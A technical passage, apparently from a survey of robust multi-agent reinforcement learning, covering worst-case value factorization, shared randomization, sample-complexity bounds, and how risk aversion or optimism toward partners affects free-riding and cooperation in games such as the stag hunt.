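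The factorization must also be able to represent the worst-case model. Making the example rectangular gives the four joint actions worst-case values of 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. No sum of individual values can produce these numbers, because the two matching pairs would have to add up to the same total as the two mismatched pairs, but the matching pairs total 1.4 and the mismatched pairs total 1.0. VDN can therefore fail on the worst case even if it fits each of the original models perfectly.

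Training needs only a small change. An ordinary algorithm moves its estimate of the team's value toward $r + \gamma Q_{\text{tot}}$, the current reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. With a contamination set of level $\rho$, and a worst possible state worth zero, the target becomes

$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,Q_{\text{tot}}.$$

This form of caution is thus the same as discounting the future more heavily. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the effective discount factor is 0.891. The total-variation version instead trains an extra network to estimate how much nature can lower the next value.

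Qu, Yeh and colleagues tested both versions on simulated heating and cooling of a building with several zones. They trained in one climate and season, then tested in others. The scores below are averages over five training runs, from tests in which both climate and season changed.

| Training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| Worst case over several training environments | 0.624 | 0.383 | 0.520 |
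| Robust, total variation | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.733 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.682 |

Total-variation training raised the ordinary scores by 9% to 43%. The evidence is strongest for VDN, because QMIX's gain of 0.042 is smaller than the standard error of either score. An existing method that trains on several environments did about as well with VDN. In some cases, robust training also improved performance in the original environment.

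In the StarCraft video game, the researchers added noise to each agent's observations of enemy positions. Small values of $\rho$ raised the win rate, while large ones made the agents too conservative. The theory assumes that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, so it does not cover this test. Tuning $\rho$ also requires some knowledge of how the environment is likely to change. For the building, the researchers chose $\rho$ by validating on two environments other than the training one.

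### Why a team may need a shared coin

When nature makes a single choice that sets the rewards for several joint actions, a team can protect itself by randomizing. Suppose two agents each choose L or R. Nature knows the team's policy but not the actions sampled from it, and decides whether (L,L) or (R,R) gives a reward of 1. Every other joint action gives 0. A team that always plays the same joint action can guarantee only 0, because nature can reward a different one. If both agents follow the same fair coin flip, they choose the rewarded pair half the time, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/2.

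Agents that randomize independently do worse. If they choose L with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they guarantee

$$\min\{pq,\ (1-p)(1-q)\} \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The bound holds because the product of the two terms is $p(1-p) \times q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16, so the terms cannot both exceed 1/4. Flipping separate fair coins achieves only 1/4 because the agents' actions mismatch in half the trials. The loss grows quickly with team size. If ten agents must all match, a shared coin still guarantees 1/2, but separate coins guarantee only 1/1,024.

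The coin helps in this example because the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, meaning that nature makes one choice that applies to the whole state. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature could set the payoff of both pairs to zero, and then no policy could guarantee anything. A designer who picks an (s,a)-rectangular set for convenience therefore loses the benefit of shared randomness. The agents do not need to communicate to share a coin, since the designer can load the same secret list of random numbers into each of them before deployment.

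von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the general solution for a team that has a common payoff, faces an adversary and cannot coordinate its randomness. The team-maxmin equilibrium gives such a team its best possible guarantee, here 1/4. It also suits problems in which the adversary is a real opponent. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) recommends it for security, where one defender may control several resources that cannot communicate.

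The order of moves matters for a team without a shared coin. Under the minmax theorem, a player in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game can guarantee the same amount whether it or its opponent commits to a randomized strategy first. Here the team guarantees 1/4 if it commits first. If nature commits first, one of the two pairs is rewarded with probability at least 1/2, and the team can choose that pair. Lecture notes from *Computational Game Solving* (2021) call this failure of the theorem a major shortcoming of team-maxmin equilibrium, and rate the equilibrium "very hard" to compute. The theorem holds again with correlated randomness, although computation can still be difficult.

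### Robustness as a penalty, and when it is hard to compute

An agent does not always have to search through an uncertainty set. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, prove that an s-rectangular robust Markov game has the same equilibria as a nominal game with a penalty added to each agent's objective. Such a penalty is called regularization. In a one-step game with uncertain rewards, agent $i$'s robust value is

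$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \pi}\big[r_i(\mathbf{a})\big] - \Omega_i(\pi),$$

where $r_i$ is the nominal reward and $\Omega_i(\pi)$ is the largest average loss that nature can inflict on policy $\pi$. In the L/R game, each matching pair has a nominal reward of 1/2, and nature can move up to 1/2 from one pair to the other. The penalty is then half the difference between the probabilities of (L,L) and (R,R), so it punishes a team for being predictable.

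The shape of the uncertainty set determines the form of the penalty, and the size of the set determines the penalty's strength. One family of sets gives the penalty $\Omega_i(\pi) = \alpha_i \lVert \pi_i \rVert_p \lVert \pi_{-i} \rVert_q$, where $\alpha_i$ is the size of the set and the norms measure how concentrated the agents' policies are. With $p = 2$, $\lVert \pi_i \rVert_p$ is 1 if agent $i$ always takes the same action and about 0.71 if it splits evenly between two. An algorithm that already handles such penalties can find a robust equilibrium. When transitions are uncertain too, the penalty also depends on the value of future states.

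Many algorithms instead give agents a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random their actions are. McMahan and colleagues extend the equivalence to this bonus, but the matching uncertainty set changes with the agents' policies, so the bonus doesn't guarantee robustness to a fixed range of errors.

Some robust games remain hard to solve despite the equivalence. McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a one-step, two-player zero-sum game with (s,a)-rectangular reward uncertainty. Without the uncertainty, linear programming solves such a game efficiently. Finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-hard when rewards partly conflict. Such an equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one.

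The proof encodes any two-player game in the players' worst cases. For example, in the backup game where working lowers an agent's reward by 0.4, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the equilibria unchanged. The rewards become (−0.4, −0.4) if both agents work, −0.4 for the worker and 0 for the rester if only one does, and (−1, −1) if both rest. Suppose every reward in the nominal game is zero, and nature can lower each player's reward in each cell to the corresponding number. The nominal game is zero-sum and trivial, but its robust version is the backup game, including the incentive to free-ride. If only the transitions are uncertain, the problem is PPAD-hard even with two states and two time steps.

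The game can be solved efficiently if each player's penalty splits into one part that depends only on its own policy and another that depends only on its opponent's. A player cannot affect the second part, so that part does not change the player's best response, and the penalized game remains zero-sum. The norm penalty above splits this way when $q = 1$, because the opponent's probabilities sum to 1 and only the player's own factor remains. McMahan and colleagues show that common sets based on the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ norms satisfy this condition.

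### How much data a robust equilibrium needs

Agents usually have to learn the nominal game from samples. Most of the theory is about how many samples they need when they can query a simulator for any state and joint action. The main obstacle is the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 individual actions but 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions.

Researchers often settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). A device draws a joint action from a distribution that may be correlated across agents, then privately recommends to each agent its own action. In a robust CCE, no agent can raise its robust value by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, but learning a CCE can take far fewer samples. The number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents, even without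 any uncertainty about the model.

Early bounds for robust games grew with the number of joint actions. Jiao and Li (2024) recount in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* that Jose Blanchet and coauthors learned a robust Nash equilibrium from existing data, with a bound that included at least the square of that number. In 2023, Shaocong Ma and coauthors avoided this dependence and learned a robust correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating after seeing its recommendation, but they had to restrict the uncertainty set severely. One of their two bounds requires the set's radius to be at most $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$, which is 0.00001 for an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, $S = 100$ states and $H = 10$ steps. The other allows a larger radius, but at most the smallest transition probability divided by the number of steps.

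In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $A_i$ the number of actions available to agent $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the size of the uncertainty set. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Work | Equilibrium | Uncertainty set | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laixi Shi and coauthors, first 2024 paper | Nash, correlated or CCE | (s,a)-rectangular, total variation | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
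| Laixi Shi and coauthors, second 2024 paper | CCE | Total variation around partners' average behavior | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Jiao and Li, December 2024 | CCE, or Nash for two-player zero-sum games | (s,a)-rectangular, contamination | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Yue Wang, November 2026 | CCE | (s,a)-rectangular, total variation | $SH^5D^4\max_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ |

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) replaced the product of the action counts with their sum by redefining the uncertainty set. Each agent first averages the possible outcomes over what its partners might do, then plans for the worst error in that average. This objective, which draws on behavioral economics, differs from planning for the worst error after each joint action.

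*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example. Partners choose with equal probability between an action that leads to a state worth 0 and one that leads to a state worth 1. The total-variation radius is 1/2. If nature responds to each action separately, it cannot lower the value of the first but lowers the second to 1/2, so the average is 1/4. If the agent first averages over its partners' actions, the two states are equally likely, and nature can move all the probability to the state worth 0, which makes the value 0.

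Jiao and Li kept the (s,a)-rectangular form but used contamination, which removes this complication. The share of outcomes that nature controls always leads to the worst state, whatever the agents do, so it lowers the value of every action equally and does not affect which actions the agents prefer. This also explains how their algorithm can learn a robust Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games without contradicting the hardness results. For a fixed number of agents, their bound matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors.

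Wang removed the dependence on joint actions for ordinary (s,a)-rectangular total-variation sets. The algorithm works backward from the last step. At each state, the agents play a one-step game many times, and in every round the algorithm queries the simulator repeatedly for the joint action they chose. All agents use the same batch of results, but each calculates its own worst case and adjusts its own policy. The batch keeps the average error small regardless of the number of states, so the algorithm doesn't have to try every joint action.

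The new bound has higher powers of $H$, $D$ and $1/\varepsilon$ than the earlier total-variation bound, so it is smaller only when there are enough agents. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, nine agents are enough with 10 steps, a radius of 0.5, an error of 0.1 and five actions per agent.

When agents learn without a simulator, nature's worst case may involve states that they never visit in the nominal environment. Farhat and colleagues construct a game where this makes any algorithm's total shortfall grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so the agents never learn to play well. They also show that the shortfall from a robust Nash equilibrium can grow with the square root of the number of joint actions even without such hidden states. Their algorithm learns from direct experience and works with sets based on either total variation or Kullback–Leibler divergence, but no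 guarantee can cover games like the one they construct.

### What carries over

Rectangular sets, step-by-step planning and penalties, the tools for a single agent's worst case, also work in fully cooperative and mixed-motive games. The only change is that in a mixed-motive game, each agent applies them to its own reward. The resulting equilibrium can be much harder to compute than a team's best joint policy.

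Robust value factorization does not carry over directly to mixed-motive problems, because it needs one team value to divide among the agents. A designer who controls all the rewards can create one by giving every agent the total reward, but must add up the rewards before taking the worst case. In the bet between two players, the total is always 0, but their separate worst cases add up to −2. Agents that only exchange their worst-case estimates would prepare for a combined loss that cannot happen. The agents also need a common uncertainty set, as the example of the two travelers showed.

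Algorithms for finding mixed-motive equilibria also run on shared-reward teams, but they guarantee only a stable outcome, not the best one. For example, two stag hunters who always hunt hare are in a CCE, even if they pool their rewards. Finding the team's best joint action can take far more computation, because ten agents with five actions each have 9.8 million joint actions, and only one of them might lead to a good outcome. Value factorization avoids trying them all by assuming that the team's value has a simple structure, and Wang's algorithm does so by accepting any stable outcome.

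A shared coin is useful in both fully cooperative and mixed-motive settings. Teammates with the same robust value have no reason to ignore the coin if following it gives the team its best guarantee. Agents with different rewards will follow it only if each expects to do at least as well as by acting alone, so the designer must check every agent's incentive as well as the group's guarantee.

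## Deciding how cautious to be about partners

The robust values above account for each agent's uncertainty about the environment but take its partners' policies as given. Partners' behavior is also uncertain, because they explore during training and may come from another training run or another company at deployment. Strategic risk aversion is caution about what other agents will do, and recent papers differ on whether it helps.

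Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that cautious agents settle for poor equilibria in cooperative tasks, and they train agents to be optimistic. Ganguly and colleagues argue that caution makes agents in a stag hunt give up sooner. Qu and colleagues find that cautious agents do more of the work and cope better with unfamiliar partners. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of game. In a stag hunt, effort is wasted unless the partner joins in, whereas in most of the tasks that Qu and colleagues study, one agent can do what the other neglects.

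### Entropic risk

The usual measure of this caution is entropic risk. Let $u_i(\pi_i, a_{-i})$ be agent $i$'s average reward when it follows policy $\pi_i$ and its partners take the actions $a_{-i}$. With risk aversion $\tau > 0$, the agent values its policy at

$$V_\tau = -\frac{1}{\tau} \log \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\Big[e^{-\tau u_i(\pi_i,\, a_{-i})}\Big].$$

The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary average, and as $\tau$ grows without limit, it approaches the worst outcome that can occur. The same number is also the solution of a worst-case problem,

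$$V_\tau = \min_{p} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim p}\big[u_i(\pi_i, a_{-i})\big] + \frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathrm{KL}(p, \pi_{-i}) \Big\}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p, \pi) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

Here an imaginary adversary replaces the partners' real behavior with $p$, but incurs a penalty that grows as $p$ moves away from the real policy. A higher $\tau$ reduces this penalty.

In the backup game, an agent that rests earns 0.9 on average if its partner works 90% of the time. At $\tau = 1$, the adversary lowers the partner's working rate to 77%, and the value of resting, including the penalty, is 0.84. At $\tau = 5$, it lowers the rate to 6% and the value to 0.45. If working subtracts 0.4 from the agent's reward, the agent earns 0.6 for certain by working, so it rests at $\tau = 1$ and works at $\tau = 5$.

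The adversary cannot use an action that the partner never takes, because the penalty would be infinite. So if the partner always works, the agent will rest no matter how cautious it is. Caution has an effect only if the partner's policy is partly random.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed uncertainty set is a special case of such a penalty, with a value of zero inside the set and infinity outside it. The paper uses separate penalties for partners and the environment because partners change their behavior as they learn, while the environment's randomness stays the same.

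### Opposite effects in the two small games

A stag hunter with risk aversion $\tau$ prefers hunting to playing safe if its partner hunts with a probability above $q_{\text{hunt}}$. An agent in the costly backup game prefers working to resting if its partner works with a probability below $q_{\text{work}}$. Setting the values of the two actions equal gives

$$q_{\text{hunt}} = \frac{e^{5\tau} - e^{-2\tau}}{e^{5\tau} - e^{-5\tau}}, \qquad q_{\text{work}} = \frac{1 - e^{-0.6\tau}}{1 - e^{-\tau}}.$$

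Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on an agent's choices as multiplying $\tau$ by ten. Hunting can earn from −5 to 5, and resting in the backup game earns 0 or 1, so each row of the table represents the same caution relative to what is at stake.

| $\tau$ in the stag hunt | Hunts if partner hunts with probability above | $\tau$ in the backup game | Works if partner works with probability below |
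|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 5 | 0.96 |

In both games the adversary makes the partner contribute less, so a cautious agent expects less help. This discourages effort in the stag hunt, where the agent stays home because the partners' efforts are complements. Caution encourages effort in the backup game, since efforts there are substitutes and the agent does the job itself.

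The table compares fixed actions, but a cautious agent can also hedge by randomizing. At $\tau = 0.1$, a stag hunter begins to hunt occasionally once its partner's rate exceeds 0.70, and hunts every time only above 0.86. At $\tau = 1$, an agent in the backup game works every time up to a partner rate of 0.60, then less often as the rate rises, and stops at 0.80. The direction of the effect is the same as with fixed actions.

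Economists had the main idea by 2002. In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, Eichberger and Kelsey studied players who face ambiguity, meaning they cannot put probabilities on what others will do. They found that ambiguity has opposite effects on complements and substitutes, and that it may reduce free-riding in voluntary donations to public goods. (The abstract seems to list the two directions in the wrong order, because as written it contradicts the free-riding result.) The effects reverse when one player's effort harms the others. For example, a firm that fears its rival will flood the market cuts its own output, even though the two firms' outputs are substitutes.

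### Two theorems about cautious partners

Qu and colleagues analyze these effects with the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, a concept from Eric Mazumdar and coauthors. Each agent maximizes $V_\tau$ plus $\varepsilon$ times the entropy of its own policy, and the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium under this combined objective. The entropy bonus makes every agent somewhat random, and the imaginary adversaries can exploit that randomness.

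Such an equilibrium can also be less sensitive to small errors. Gonzales and colleagues consider two agents that earn 1 if both choose the first option and $\alpha$ if both choose the second. If the agents always play the better equilibrium, they switch from the first option to the second when their estimate of $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 1.01. With enough caution and randomness, there is only one equilibrium, and it shifts gradually as the estimate changes. But a designer can't assume that the equilibrium is unique, because the costly backup game with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ has three equilibria until $\tau$ reaches about 0.83.

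The first theorem covers agents that choose how much effort to put in. Their shared reward increases with total effort, with diminishing returns, and each agent incurs a private penalty that grows with the square of its own effort. Qu and colleagues prove that, within the range of $\tau$ for which the equilibrium exists, the expected shared reward always rises as the agents become more risk-averse.

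In their example, two robots push an object toward a target. If they push with forces $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the target is 1, each receives $-\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2$ and bears a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, each robot's average force is

$$m = \frac{1}{3 - \tau/2}, \qquad 0 \le \tau < 2.$$

Without caution, each robot pushes with an average force of 1/3, so the object stops a third of the way short. At $\tau = 1$ the force is 0.4, which maximizes the robots' total reward. As $\tau$ approaches 2, the force approaches 1/2 and the object reaches the target on average, but the extra pushing lowers the total reward. Each robot's expected reward rises from −0.861 without caution to −0.850 at $\tau = 1$, then falls to −0.875 as $\tau$ approaches 2. Caution gives a higher reward than no caution up to $\tau \approx 1.71$.

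This is because a cautious robot acts as if missing the target were more serious. At $\tau = 1$, it acts as if the penalty were twice as steep. The gain of 0.011 is small next to the 0.75 that each robot loses because both push with random force. The theorem assumes diminishing returns, which guarantees that efforts are substitutes, so the theorem does not apply to a job that needs both agents.

The second theorem concerns free-riding in symmetric games with two agents and finitely many actions. Qu and colleagues measure free-riding by the gap $\delta$ between the agents' expected private costs. No equilibrium has a gap larger than $\delta$ if

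$$\tau > \frac{2\,(\varepsilon \log n + \bar v)\,(\Delta c)^2}{\varepsilon^2\, \delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions, $\Delta c$ is the difference between the highest and lowest cost, and $\bar v$ bounds the range of rewards. The proof has three steps. The entropy bonus keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum, which limits the adversary's penalty. With a high $\tau$, each agent's objective is therefore close to its pure worst case. Both agents have the same worst-case problem with a single solution, so their policies must be close to that solution and to each other.

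In the backup game with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formula requires $\tau$ to exceed about 1,230 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. Solving the equilibrium equations shows that free-riding disappears at about $\tau = 0.83$, so the guarantee is very loose. Without caution, each training run can settle into either of two equilibria, in which one agent works 88% of the time and the other 20%. If both equilibria are equally likely, the pair's total reward is as follows.

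| $\tau$ | Partners from the same run | Partners from separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Cautious agents do worse than free-riding pairs that trained together, because two cautious agents sometimes both work or both rest. Cautious agents do better with partners from other runs, because every cautious run learns the same policy and no agent depends on a particular role.

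Equal costs do not guarantee that either agent works. The stag hunt also fits the second theorem, because the payoffs used above (5, 2 and −5) come from giving both agents 12 if both hunt and 2 otherwise, then subtracting 7 from each hunter. Enough caution removes free-riding from this game too, but by keeping both agents at home. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and extreme caution, each hunts less than 0.1% of the time.

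### Training with an imaginary partner

Computing the exact worst case is too slow for large problems. Qu and colleagues instead train the adversary as a second policy, in an algorithm called strategically risk-averse policy optimization (SRPO). It builds on independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy in small, limited steps. SRPO repeats three steps for each agent:

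1. The agent plays with its adversary in the partner's place, and records the results.
2. The agent changes its policy to earn more.
3. The adversary changes its policy to make the agent earn less, minus a penalty of $1/\tau$ times its divergence from the real partner's current policy.

The penalty keeps the adversary close to behavior the partner might plausibly show, though its behavior need not serve a real partner's interests. Training takes about twice as long as with IPPO. If the agents are interchangeable, they can share one policy and one adversary, which replaces a randomly chosen agent in each round of data collection.

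A proof that simple gradient learning converges in two-player games supports the design, but it holds only under strict conditions. In the costly backup game, the entropy weight must be at least about 2.2. Each agent would then work between 45% and 57% of the time whatever its partner did, which is close to tossing a coin. The case for SRPO therefore depends on experiments.

In the Overcooked task with private movement costs, all 30 IPPO runs ended in free-riding, and scores dropped sharply with new partners. SRPO with $\tau = 10$ removed the free-riding and scored higher in training, and its scores barely fell with new partners. Small values of $\tau$ did not remove the free-riding. Qu and colleagues also tried fictitious co-play, which trains an agent against a pool of frozen partners. They used 30 snapshots from ten earlier runs as the pool. Those partners had learned similar habits, and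 the new agent learned to free-ride on them.

In Tag, two chasers share a reward when either one catches a runner. IPPO chasers did well with their training partner and runner, but much worse when either changed. SRPO chasers did slightly worse in training, but their performance dropped far less after such a change. In a simulated warehouse, both methods trained with four robots and then ran with up to ten. IPPO robots made fewer deliveries as collisions became more common. SRPO matched IPPO with four robots and did much better with ten.

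In the last experiment, Qu and colleagues trained small language models to debate grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. Two models answer separately, then revise their answers twice after reading each other's work. Across six pairings of Qwen models, SRPO raised the rate at which both ended with the right answer by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, with the largest gain from 71.0% to 84.8%. With an untrained Llama model as the partner, the Qwen models' own accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. Each model had only one training run per method, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation between runs. The Overcooked and Tag experiments, with 30 runs per method, provide much stronger evidence.

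### When effort is free

Private costs explain much of this benefit, so it might disappear in a shared-reward team, as it does in the two-robot example. As the cost of pushing approaches zero, each robot's average force approaches half the target at any level of caution. At a tenth of the original cost, neutral robots already push with a force of 0.476, against an optimum of 0.488. The second theorem's measure of free-riding is also always zero when costs are zero, so there is no free-riding to remove.

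Caution can still help a shared-reward team avoid arbitrary conventions. Even without caution, a little randomness in the partner's policy breaks the tie between working and resting in the free backup game, as machine faults do. Caution strengthens the resulting preference for working.

In the stag hunt, pooling the rewards reduces the harm that caution does. The neutral threshold of 0.35 rises to 0.41 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.49 at $\tau = 0.5$, and it never exceeds 0.50. A selfish hunter can guarantee itself 2 by staying home, but a hunter with pooled rewards can't, because it shares the loss if its partner hunts alone.

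Two experiments suggest that caution can help even when no agent bears a loss alone. In Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, SRPO's score dropped less than IPPO's when partners came from different training runs. That comparison used ten runs per method, a reduced deck and a very low risk aversion of 0.01. Earlier work had improved Hanabi cross-play by tuning the entropy weight alone, so caution may not be necessary in that game. The Tag experiment is more convincing because the chasers share their reward and adjusting entropy alone did not solve the problem.

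### Optimistic learning

Zhang and colleagues reverse the sign of entropic risk, so that good outcomes get the extra weight:

$$\frac{1}{\tau} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tau u}\big] = \max_p \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u] - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, \pi) \Big\}.$$

An imaginary helper replaces the adversary and improves the team's behavior, again with a penalty for departing from the real policy. In the pooled stag hunt, the helper lowers the threshold for hunting from 0.35 to 0.28 at $\tau = 0.1$ and to 0.05 at $\tau = 0.5$.

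Optimism addresses a problem called relative overgeneralization, in which agents reject a good joint action because it goes badly with partners who are still exploring. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents that each move around a ring of four positions. The agents receive the highest reward when both stand at position 2, but they receive −10 if one strays to position 1 or 3. Standing together at position 4 is safer but gives a smaller reward. Neutral agents spent most of their time at position 4, and optimistic agents at position 2.

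The evidence from a more realistic task is weaker. Two agents tilted a table to keep a ball near the center, with ten runs per method. Optimistic learning averaged 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary independent learning. Hysteretic Q-learning is an older method that makes smaller updates after bad results than after good ones. Each difference from optimistic learning is only about one and a half standard errors. The version of optimistic learning that learns from samples also assumes a deterministic environment. In a random one, it would give extra weight to good luck as well as to good teamwork.

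A designer can limit the risk by making optimism temporary. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that first rate each action by the top quarter of its possible returns, then gradually include the rest. It tests this method on predators that earn 10 for catching prey together and lose 2 for catching it alone. It warns that agents that remain risk-seeking do poorly in long tasks, because they keep chasing high rewards instead of using what they have learned.

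Zhang and colleagues assume that all agents receive identical rewards. When rewards differ, a partner can exploit an agent's optimism. Suppose an optimistic agent has the usual stag hunt payoffs, but its partner receives 6 for staying home while the agent hunts. If the partner knows how trusting the agent is, it can hunt just often enough to keep the agent hunting.

| Agent's attitude | How often the partner hunts | Agent's average reward | Partner's average reward |
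|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, $\tau = 0.5$ | 22% | −2.8 | 5.8 |
| Neutral | 70% | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Cautious, $\tau = 0.5$ | 98% | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The optimistic agent would earn 2 by staying home, and its trust in its partner makes it exploitable. The cautious agent does best because the partner can respond to its demands. If the partner's machinery failed in 10% of rounds regardless of what the partner intended, the same caution would end the hunt.

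### Caution about updates

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving rewards unchanged and being cautious about learning from them. Their argument against ordinary caution uses a measure related to entropic risk, approximately the average reward minus $\beta$ times its standard deviation. If a partner hunts with probability $q$, the reward from hunting has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\Delta$, where $\Delta = 10$ is the difference in reward between succeeding and hunting alone. The reward from playing safe doesn't vary, so any positive $\beta$ raises the trust needed to hunt, consistent with the table of thresholds above.

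Their formula understates the effect. It raises the threshold of 0.70 by $\beta\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}/\Delta$, but $\Delta$ should cancel because the average reward from hunting also grows in proportion to it. The correct increase is $\beta\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is about 0.046, compared with 0.005 under the published formula.

The proposed remedy, called RATTL, estimates how often the partner hunts and shrinks the agent's learning step after a hunt when the partner is unpredictable. With an estimated hunting rate $\hat p$, it multiplies the step by

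$$\frac{1}{1 + \beta\, \hat p\,(1 - \hat p)}.$$

Steps after playing safe stay the same size. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that this always lowers the trust needed to hunt, but the result depends on the baseline $b$, the recent average reward with which the agent compares each new reward. Working through their condition for a small $\beta$ gives a threshold of about

$$0.70 - \beta\,(b - 2)\,\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10}.$$

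The threshold falls only if the baseline exceeds 2, the reward for playing safe. The published formula corresponds to a baseline of $b = 3$. When the partner hunts 70% of the time, both actions earn 2 on average, so the baseline drifts toward 2 and the threshold no longer falls. An agent that has recently hunted successfully has a higher baseline and will keep hunting for a while despite some failures. RATTL may therefore preserve cooperation through a short disturbance, but this is not evidence of a lasting change.

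Two of the paper's three predictions also do not match its theorem. For $\beta = 1$, the theorem gives thresholds of about 0.68 for the stag hunt and 0.55 for a game labeled Chicken, but the table of predictions lists 0.58 and 0.45. The entry for the third game, 0.26, is correct.

The experiments are hard to interpret because the meaning of $\beta$ changes. In the description of the algorithm, positive values are cautious and negative ones are risk-seeking. In the main experiment, the reported results are stable cooperation for $\beta = 1$, labeled risk-seeking, and safe play for $\beta = -1$, labeled risk-averse. In a further comparison, $\beta = 1$ is labeled risk-averse, and cooperation reportedly falls to about 0.5 when partners are very noisy.

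More hunting is not necessarily better, either. The main experiment draws the partner's policy at random at every step. If the draw favors neither action, the partner hunts half the time, and an agent that always hunts averages a reward of 0 when it could have averaged 2. Under heavy noise, RATTL with $\beta = 1$ hunted in more than 92% of rounds, which would be a serious mistake with such a partner. Ganguly and colleagues are right that caution about rewards discourages stag hunting, but they do not establish that RATTL is a good remedy.

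### Choosing the degree of caution

A designer can begin by asking what the agent should do if its partner contributes nothing. Caution will encourage useful effort if the agent should do the job itself, but it will discourage cooperation if the agent should not attempt the job alone. Some tasks contain both cases. For example, two robots may need each other to lift a heavy shelf but be able to cover each other's aisles. A single value of $\tau$ can then help with one part of the task and hurt the other, so the designer should test the parts separately.

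When efforts are substitutes, it makes sense to raise $\tau$ until the score with partners from other runs stops improving, and to check how much the original team's score drops. In the backup game with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the total reward of cautious pairs peaks at $\tau \approx 10.6$. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards. In Tag, Qu and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 0.1, so their setting of 10 would be 1 on the original scale.

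When efforts are complements, neutrality is the better starting point. A designer who still wants some protection can measure how reliable partners are and use the threshold to find how large $\tau$ can be. If partners hunt at least 90% of the time, $\tau$ must stay below about 0.25 for the agent to keep hunting. If they hunt less than 70% of the time, a selfish agent is right not to hunt, and making partners more reliable will help more than adjusting the agent's attitude to risk.

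Optimism helps agents find a good joint action when they share a reward and their efforts are complements, but it should fade before deployment. In the costly backup game, it does harm even in training. An optimistic agent expects its partner to do the job, so at $\tau = 1$ it works only if the partner's rate is below 0.48, compared with 0.60 for a neutral agent.

### What carries over

Entropic risk and SRPO work in both settings without changes to the algorithm, because each adversary needs only its own agent's reward and the partners' current policies. The caution they produce can reduce free-riding in a mixed-motive game with substitute efforts, but in a shared-reward team it can only make agents less dependent on the habits of their training partners. For a shared-reward team, the designer should therefore first check whether more randomness in training has the same effect.

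Optimistic learning transfers poorly from shared-reward teams to mixed-motive games. A designer who controls all the agents' rewards can pool them during training and use optimism to find a good joint policy. Before the agents meet partners with other interests, the designer needs to return them to their individual rewards and to neutral or cautious learning, and check that the policy is still a best response.

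## Training with adversarial partners without teaching sabotage

SRPO's adversary stays close to the real partner's behavior. A designer may want a harder test, with a training partner that searches for the agent's weaknesses. Self-play supplies such a partner automatically in zero-sum games, but in shared-reward games the designer has to build one, and the obvious method fails.

### Why self-play hides a team's weaknesses

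In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays rock too often soon meets an opponent that has learned to play paper, because paper earns the opponent more. The agent then has to correct the habit. In a shared-reward game, by contrast, a partner that tries a move its teammate can't handle loses reward itself, so it learns to avoid the move, and the teammate never learns to deal with it.

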